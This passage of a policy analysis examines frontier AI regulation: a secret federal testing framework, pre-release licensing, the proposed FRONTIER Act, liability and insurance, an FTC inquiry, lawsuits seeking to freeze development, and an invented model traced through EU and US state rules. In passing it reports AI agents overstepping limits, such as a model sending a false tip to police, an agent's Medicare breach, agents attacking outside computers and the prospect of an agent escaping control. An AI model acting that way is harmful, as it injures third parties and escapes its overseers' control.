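As of October, the administration had not published the framework for early access. Conner notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November, *The Information* reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

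People who want licensing have reason to dislike this secrecy. They can't check whether officials test models for the most serious dangers, or whether officials approved a model after demanding tests or only a short conversation with its developer. Other developers also can't copy a secret standard. If the standard does restrict sharing with other governments, it could also cut off the voluntary access that Britain's AISI depends on.

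Opponents of licensing object that a company can't follow a rule it hasn't read. Such a company doesn't know how long a review will take or what would justify a refusal, and it can't show that officials treated a competitor more generously. Investors and customers can't plan for a release that officials might stop without warning. Even a company that has seen the framework may be reluctant to criticise officials who will review its next model.

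Officials have good reasons to keep some details secret. If they published the exact hacking tasks, a developer could train its model to pass them, and a criminal could learn which attacks the government feared most. But without revealing the tasks, officials could publish the dangers they test for, the level of risk that leads to a refusal, the time limit for a decision and the appeal process.

The July FRONTIER Act would require much of this for emergency orders. The Secretary would have to publish every final order, with redactions where necessary, and send each one to Congress within three days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these orders would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The text applies this limit to the president too.

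That limit might not have prevented the June restrictions, because it covers only actions based wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could avoid it by saying they acted for another reason, such as protecting a technological lead over China. A company could challenge that explanation in court but would have to show the real reason for the decision.

### Delay

Opponents of approval before release argue that it would keep useful models from the public. The model in the earlier example brings $10 billion of benefits a year, so delaying it for a 30-day review costs about $820 million. The model's expected catastrophic loss is $100 million, so even a review that removed all the risk would cost more than it saved. A review that halved the risk would be worth its cost only if the chance of a $1 trillion disaster were above about 1 in 600.

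This calculation is a fair objection to reviewing every model for the same length of time. It is a weaker objection to a short review of the few models that reach a new level of capability, which may be more likely to cause a disaster. Officials can also reduce the delay by testing a model while its developer prepares the launch. A company could first release the model to people who maintain important software, so that they can use it to repair flaws before attackers get access.

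The length of a review depends on who carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that a proposed federal assessment gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. But the institute counted only about five frontier laboratories, and thought that relying on government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors.

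A legislature also has to decide what happens when a review is late. If approval is automatic after 30 days, a short-staffed agency will let through models it hasn't examined. If the developer has to wait until the review is finished, officials can block a model by leaving it in the queue. A compromise would allow one extension if the agency gave written reasons and described the test it still needed to run.

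### Open-weight models

An order to stop an open-weight model comes too late once people have downloaded its parameters. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but not unconnected people who had already downloaded the model.

This is the best argument for requiring approval before release, at least for the most capable open-weight models. Developers and researchers who favour open weights object that such a rule would burden them most. They can't promise to monitor users or strengthen safeguards later, so their models might fail a test that equally capable closed models would pass. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model in ways its developer might not allow, and let a small company or a hospital run the model without sending data to anyone else.

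An American licence would also do little about weights published abroad. A Chinese company such as DeepSeek could publish a model's weights without US government approval, and Americans could download them. If the foreign model is as capable as the one officials have blocked, the block protects almost nobody and an American company loses its customers. If it is several months behind, the block gives software maintainers and public health agencies those months to prepare.

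A legislature could ask for stronger evidence as a release becomes harder to reverse. To offer a model to its own customers, a developer might need to show only that it can detect misuse, but to publish the weights, it might have to test the model with its safeguards removed. The July FRONTIER text includes part of this idea, since it lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

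### Political misuse

An official who can stop a model's release can use that power to punish or reward its developer. A government might hold back a model because the company had criticised the government, or approve one quickly because the company agreed to make its answers friendlier to the president. In either case, the government could cite safety as its reason, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this if the evidence was secret.

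The events of June made this worry more concrete. Hashim describes Anthropic's draft as written by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. On this view, the draft's requirement to go to court first protects against arbitrary decisions, even if it also slows reasonable ones. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic feared rules being used against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone.

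The July FRONTIER Act has some protection against misuse, including written reasons, time limits and a hearing. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer and could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, who is supposed to be the government's expert. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if the department had already published methods for one, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

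Congress could close this gap by making the department publish its methods before using the power, with an exception for the first few months. It could also give the decision to a commission with members from both parties, whose fixed terms would make them harder to dismiss. A commission might be slower in an emergency, so the Secretary could keep the power to issue a short-term provisional order.

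Developers also have a self-interest in the decision. A company that would earn billions from a release has a reason to underestimate the danger, and voters can't remove its managers.

### Free speech

In the United States, a licensing requirement for releasing models would also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, known as prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

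Export controls on software have faced the same objection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit found that licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, and the government relaxed the rules. A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights could still use the opinion's reasoning.

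The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what a model can do, regardless of the ideas the model expresses. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers is acting as a tool, and its parameters are numbers that nobody reads for meaning. This reply is strongest when the law covers hacking and weapons, and would be much weaker if officials could refuse a licence because a model was too persuasive or gave answers they considered politically harmful.

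If courts applied the *Freedman* conditions, Anthropic's draft would have an advantage over the July FRONTIER Act because it would require the government to prove its case to a judge before stopping a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the only argument a developer could bring to court during the first 45 days is that the power itself, or the Secretary's authority, was unconstitutional. The developer would have to wait for a final order to argue that the Secretary had the facts wrong.

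## Making developers answer for harm

If nobody stops a dangerous release, liability can still make the developer pay for the harm that follows. A court looks at the outcome and decides who bears the loss, and a developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand. Regulatory fines, by contrast, go to the state, and a company can owe one even if nobody was hurt.

### Negligence and strict liability

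Under negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim must still prove the harm and its cause, but the developer is liable even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Suppose a criminal uses Heron, the invented model that failed all 30 of its hacking attempts, to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital loses $40 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay no matter how well it had tested Heron. In a negligence case, the developer could cite its tests as evidence of care, but the hospital's lawyers would point out that it had stopped eight attempts at the token limit while Heron was still making progress, and had never tested Heron with a simple note-taking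 tool.

Some American judges decide such questions with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If rerunning Heron's eight attempts would have cost $200,000 and led to safeguards that cut the chance of the hospital attack by two percentage points, the benefit was 0.02 × $40 million = $800,000. The developer was careless to skip the reruns.

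A court can apply this formula only to precautions it knows about. It is unlikely to ask whether the company should have spent another year on safety research, or whether it should have built the model at all. Strict liability gives the company a reason to consider those questions itself. The Institute for Law & AI argues similarly in a commentary on California's SB 1047 that developers should ask how to make their systems safe, rather than which requirements they must meet.

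A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering an injury. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses.

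Critics say strict liability would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. But developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. If a model brings its users $10 billion of benefits, earns its developer $1 billion in profit before liability and carries $2 billion of expected liability, the developer will withhold it even though society would gain from its release.

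The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, falls between the two approaches. A person suing over a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant would therefore have to show a flaw in the product, whereas a negligence claim depends on how the developer behaved.

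### How testing duties enter a lawsuit

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, though employees in the state can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also leave enforcement to state officials. None of the three laws appears to give victims a new right to damages when a developer skips a test or fails to follow its framework. Victims can still sue for negligence and use as evidence the documents these laws require.

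A developer's framework can help either side in a lawsuit. A developer that kept its testing promises can show that it had a plan and followed it. If it cut the tests short to meet a launch date, the victim can show that the company knew what care required and didn't do it. California courts can also presume negligence when a defendant broke a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. No court has yet decided whether breaking a frontier AI framework would lead to that presumption.

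Industry practice is also evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had no radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, a developer could be negligent even if its tests were as good as its rivals'.

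*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from the experience of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. This is plausible when a developer's records show good work. But detailed records also preserve warnings that staff ignored, so a company that expects to be careless has a reason to write less down unless the law requires detailed records.

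A safe harbour makes compliance with set procedures a defence against liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have given developers a conditional shield from liability in return for disclosing how they trained their models and what the models were designed to do, according to VentureBeat (2025). This would have given developers more certainty and the public more information. The danger is that a developer would have no financial reason to do more than the listed steps, even if it knew they were inadequate. A procedural duty can therefore replace a substantive one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations.

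### A $500 billion loss

Liability works best when the company can afford to pay for all the harm it causes. Imagine that a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected harm is

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million.

The company can lose no more than it has, so its expected payment is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

The company therefore has a financial reason to count only 10% of the expected harm. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it. A different safeguard that reduced the loss from $500 billion to $100 billion would save the company nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

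A company worth $1 trillion could pay the whole $500 billion, so it would have reason to take the full amount into account. However, it might put its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. Suppose 10 of every 100 attempted attacks succeed without a model and 15 succeed with one. The model then made the difference in 5 of every 15 successful attacks that used it, or one in three. A civil court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone every victim would lose, including the third who would have been spared without the model. A victim could win on statistics alone only if the model had more than doubled the success rate. Chat logs might provide better evidence in a particular case, but an open-weight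 model running on the attacker's own computer may leave none. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only the need to prove carelessness. If victims of the $500 billion disaster could prove cause only half the time, the company would have reason to count just 5% of the expected harm.

Money also can't compensate the dead. A court can award damages to their families, but a disaster that killed most of a country's people might leave no families to sue and no court to hear their claims.

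### Insurance and punitive damages

Requiring insurance is one way to make the company take more of the harm into account. If the law made it buy $200 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be $200 million and the company's own expected loss would still be $50 million. Together they would bear half of the expected harm. The $100 million safeguard would then save the company $125 million, including $100 million through a lower premium, so the company would have reason to buy it.

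This depends on the insurer noticing the safeguard and pricing it correctly, which is hard without a record of past disasters. It also depends on an insurer being willing to sell the cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's November securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. In exchange, the law caps their total liability, so the public still bears the largest losses.

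Courts could also respond to near misses with punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to face consequences when they cause limited harm in a way that suggests catastrophe was reasonably likely. Suppose the failure that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $500 billion loss causes only $5 million of damage. The company could not have paid $450 billion of the larger loss, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of that shortfall equals an expected loss of $450 million. If the court added that amount in punitive damages, a company that expected such awards would take almost the whole risk into account. The company could also pay the award, because it would come before the disaster that would bankrupt it.

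American law makes an award of that size difficult. Most states require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a developer that had tested well would usually not owe them. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above about nine times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. This one would be 90 times, although judges may consider likely harm as well as actual harm. The plaintiff would also have to convince a jury that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million. If an AI agent escaped but injured nobody, there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit.

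### Liability for a model's unintended acts

The December 2026 draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call the liability rules ambitious. The rule targets results, and it seems to cover the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police and the Medicare breach by OpenAI's agent. In a negligence case, either company might argue that it could not have foreseen what its model did. A strict version of the rule would make that argument irrelevant, but a version that excused developers who had tested carefully would be much closer to negligence.

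The rule would probably not cover a model helping a terrorist with a virus, since the user intended the result. It would therefore deal with loss of control better than with deliberate misuse. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have led to new calls for a law like the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed and then withdrew. Part of the debate is over who should pay for harm a model causes during testing, before anyone has bought it. A revised EU directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but compensates only individuals, so a company or public agency hacked by an AI agent would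 need another basis for its claim.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is using a much older law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) lists the subjects of the demands as security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

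The inquiry covers both statements and conduct. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving customers even if no harm follows. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. An unfairness claim could cover careless testing, but it is harder to prove than a misleading advertisement because it involves the same disputed weighing of benefits and risks as a decision to stop a release.

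The demands don't mean that either company broke the law. If the FTC finds a violation, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this general ban. It often negotiates an order instead, and in privacy cases these orders have commonly required a security programme and regular outside assessments for 20 years. An inquiry that began with statements could therefore end in procedural duties.

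### Lawsuits to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports. The suit targets conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

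- recursive self-improvement
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could get out of their developers' control

The plaintiffs cite as evidence the agents' attacks on outside computers and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and that the risk to the public is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares.

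California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against an unlawful or unfair business practice, but not damages. They must first show they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission, which may help nonprofits sue under the law.

The companies could argue that the legislature chose disclosure over a ban by passing SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047. Courts can't use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that another law clearly permits. But the state's supreme court held in 1999 that failing to prohibit something isn't the same as permitting it, and SB 53 doesn't expressly permit a developer to release a dangerous model. A judge who accepted the plaintiffs' case would still have to decide which models to stop and what evidence would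 let work resume, with far less technical help than a regulator would have. An order would also leave rivals outside the case free to continue.

State governments have asked for similar orders. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of both misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. Three months later, the state requested an order that would let OpenAI build new models only under outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in November, but that OpenAI said after the filing it had paused training its most capable models until it added safeguards. Eight other states sued the company in October over harm to users. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that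 those models share human values.

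## One model taken through the rules

This case is invented. Saltmarsh, a privately held AI company with offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026. It will release a model called Plover, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois on 1 March 2027. Plover is its first model above either the EU or the American threshold, and staff in all three offices work on it. Saltmarsh has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

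Over the 36 months before the release, Saltmarsh earned $4 billion and spent $6 billion on AI. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer but not a very large one, so it would not need a licensed verifier.

### What Saltmarsh must do, and when

This example covers only the main duties under laws enacted by December 2026. On 1 July 2026, Saltmarsh decided to train Plover. It began training on 3 August and let its staff use the model from the start of January.

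Before release:

- **By 15 July 2026:** Notify the European Commission that Plover will exceed the EU threshold.
- **3 August 2026:** Have a frontier AI framework online for California, because Saltmarsh becomes a large frontier developer when training starts.
- **By 10 August 2026:** Send the AI Office an unredacted copy of its EU framework, if it confirmed the document on 3 August.
- **By 1 January 2027:** File disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and pay each state's charge. Make sure the framework is detailed enough for New York. Tell risk staff in Illinois about their whistleblower rights.
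- **1 February 2027:** Give outside evaluators access to Plover, so that they have the 20 business days the Code recommends.
- **Before the release on 1 March 2027:** Send the model report to the AI Office.

On the day:

- **1 March 2027:** Publish a transparency report that satisfies all three states, with machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois. For the EU, publish a summary of the training content and give technical documentation to firms that build on Plover.

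Afterwards:

- **Around 1 April 2027, then every three months:** Send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless Saltmarsh has arranged another schedule.
- **By 3 August 2027:** Review the California framework.
- **By 1 September 2027:** Engage outside evaluators again for the EU, if Plover is still among Saltmarsh's most capable models.
- **From 1 January 2028:** Follow a framework that meets Illinois's requirements and hire an auditor for the first yearly audit.
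- **By 1 March 2028:** Assess whether the EU framework is still adequate.

The disclosure statements are due two months before the release because New York and Illinois require a developer to file one before developing a frontier model in the state, as well as before deploying it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the state's new AI office add reporting requirements by regulation, so Saltmarsh should check for new rules before March.

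It is less certain when Illinois starts requiring transparency reports, because section 10(c)(2) of the Illinois General Assembly's Public Act ties the reports' risk summaries to a framework that isn't due until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties as starting in January 2027. Saltmarsh can avoid the problem by publishing the same report for all three states.

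California may add more duties later. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order that revived parts of the bill the governor had vetoed. In November, the governor announced next steps on mandatory standards. The state also enacted two laws on AI auditing in September. One requires an official registry of auditors, but not until 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

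The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed those two laws because it feared that separate state rules would fragment AI regulation. The three state laws are similar enough that Saltmarsh should be able to meet most of their requirements with one framework and one transparency report, but it will need much more evidence for the EU model report.

### Four versions of the release

Saltmarsh's framework is the same in every version. In it, Saltmarsh promises a 20-day hacking test with Plover's safeguards off, a repeat of the test by outside evaluators, and an executive review of the results before release. Saltmarsh doesn't promise to withhold a model that proves dangerous.

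In the careful versions, Saltmarsh does everything it promised. In the poor versions, its staff test Plover for two days with the safeguards on, and no outsider repeats the test. The company publishes an honest description of what it did and concludes that Plover is safe.

The harmless version of Plover can't break into even a weakly defended network, while the dangerous version can shut down a regional power grid without human help. The careful test reveals this ability, but the two-day test misses it. After the careful test, Saltmarsh reports the ability, argues that Plover's benefits justify the risk, and releases the model.

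The table treats the July FRONTIER Act as if it were fully in force. "State laws" means the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Version | Rules | Breach? | Could anyone stop the release? | Clause that causes doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful test, harmless model | All | No | No | None |
| Careful test, dangerous model | EU | Probably | Yes | Code, Commitment 4: Saltmarsh proposes what risk is acceptable |
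| Careful test, dangerous model | State laws | No | Not under these laws | New York section 1424: other legal remedies remain |
| Careful test, dangerous model | FRONTIER Act | No | Unclear | Section 2(13): meaning of "imminent" |
| Poor test, harmless model | EU | Yes | Unlikely | Article 93: the measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Poor test, harmless model | State laws | Yes in California and New York; unclear in Illinois | Not under these laws | Illinois sections 10(a) and 25(a): start of the duty; New York section 1424 |
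| Poor test, harmless model | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Unclear | Section 4(j)(2): reach of an injunction |
| Poor test, dangerous model | EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Poor test, dangerous model | State laws | Yes in California and New York; unclear in Illinois | Not under these laws | Illinois sections 10(a) and 25(a); New York section 1424 |
| Poor test, dangerous model | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Unclear | Sections 2(13) and 4(j)(2) |

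In the EU, "yes" means that the Commission could ask Saltmarsh to withdraw Plover and fine the company if it refused. Nobody has to approve the release beforehand. The model report may arrive only days before 1 March, so officials would probably act after customers had started using the model. If Saltmarsh had tested poorly, officials might first have to run their own tests to discover the danger.

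### The uncertain answers

Illinois doesn't require Saltmarsh to follow a framework until 2028. But section 25(a) of the engrossed Illinois bill penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and sets no separate start date for the penalty. Saltmarsh already has a framework because California requires one, so the Illinois attorney general could argue that the penalty applies from 2027. Saltmarsh could reply, more persuasively, that the legislature is unlikely to have meant to punish companies for breaching a duty before it began.

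None of the three state laws expressly lets an official ask a court to block a release, but a more general law might. New York's section 1424 says its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and Illinois has a similar clause. California's attorney general can seek a court order against an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Breaking SB 53 could count as such a practice, although no court has decided this.

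The attorney general would then have a simpler case against Saltmarsh if Plover were harmless but poorly tested than if it were dangerous but well tested. Saltmarsh would have broken its framework by testing poorly. If it had tested well, it would have complied with SB 53, so the state would have to show that the release was unfair or broke some other law.

The July FRONTIER text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar problem. Section 4(j)(2) lets the U.S. attorney general seek an injunction "ensuring compliance" with the duties on frameworks and reports. A judge could order Saltmarsh to run the tests it had promised, and might keep Plover off the market until they were finished. But if Saltmarsh had tested Plover carefully, the clause would be no use against the model, even though it is dangerous. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, but even a provisional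 one requires a preliminary determination that Plover presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act might not both apply. Section 9(b) would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Those duties are mostly procedural in the sense used here, so "substantive" must have a broader meaning in the clause, or the clause would have little effect. It is also unclear whether "new" covers state laws passed before the federal Act. If it does, Saltmarsh would escape most of the state duties and answer to the federal government instead.

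If Congress had passed the July text on 1 January 2027, Saltmarsh would not have needed a federal framework until 2028. The power to issue emergency orders has no such delay, so the Secretary could have used it against Plover in March.

### A fine for the harmless model

Saltmarsh could owe up to $1 million in California and $1 million in New York for releasing the harmless Plover after a two-day test, but it would owe nothing under either law for releasing the dangerous Plover after a careful test.

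The fine for the harmless release is defensible. On 1 March nobody at Saltmarsh knew that Plover was harmless, because the company had skipped the work that would have shown it. For the same reason, police stop drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone. The lack of any penalty for the dangerous release is much harder to defend, because Saltmarsh knew what Plover could do.

In New York and Illinois, the frontier AI law itself forbids a release only if the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, but the law doesn't require it to include anything about what the company's models can do. Neither law would therefore prohibit Saltmarsh from releasing the dangerous model if it had filed both statements on time. If it filed them on 1 March instead of 1 January, it could owe $59,000 in each state for the 59-day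 delay, even if Plover were harmless.

If Saltmarsh tests Plover poorly and Plover is dangerous, Saltmarsh breaks the same framework promises as it would if Plover were harmless. New York bases its fine on "the severity of the violation", so a court might impose a larger one because the missing test would have revealed a serious danger. Saltmarsh's claim that Plover is safe would also be false. The company could rely on the good-faith exception, but it would struggle to show that two days of testing with the safeguards on made the claim reasonable.

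Saltmarsh could change several of these answers by rewriting its framework before the release. If it promised to withhold any model that could shut down a power grid, releasing the dangerous Plover would break the law in California and New York. If it promised only a discussion among executives, the two-day test would probably be lawful in California, but New York might object that the framework lacked the required detail. The EU would still find a breach, because its testing standard doesn't depend on Saltmarsh's promises.

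The EU can act against the dangerous release, but its rules also give Saltmarsh a reason to avoid finding the danger, because a careful test would give officials the evidence they need to demand a withdrawal. If Saltmarsh expected such a test to show that Plover was dangerous, it might prefer to test poorly and risk a fine, unless it thought the AI Office would test Plover itself.

### The stolen weights

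On 10 April 2027, 40 days after the release, thieves copy Plover's weights. Saltmarsh discovers the theft the same day, and nobody is hurt.

| Authority | Must Saltmarsh report the theft? | Deadline | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, as a signatory of the Code | 15 April | Code, Commitment 9 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | None | Section 22757.11(d)(1) |
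| New York Department of Financial Services | No | None | Section 1420(4)(a) |
| Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | No | None | Section 5 |
| US Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, if the July FRONTIER Act were law | Yes | 13 April | Sections 2(7)(A) and 4(h)(1) |

If Saltmarsh reported to the AI Office on 15 April and had not resolved the incident, METR's summary of the Code implies a further report by 13 May. If the company had not signed the Code, it could have argued that Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act didn't require a report.

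The answers are the same whether Plover is harmless or dangerous, even though the state laws have a 24-hour rule for imminent risks to life. In the text of SB 53 reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses such a risk, and a theft that has injured nobody is not one. Saltmarsh could believe that the thieves were about to attack a power grid and still have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the theft would count as an incident, so Saltmarsh would have to warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering that the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

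California and New York could still fine Saltmarsh for not reporting the theft if it had promised in its own framework to report every theft of weights to state officials. They could also fine it if the thieves got in because staff had ignored a security measure promised in the framework.
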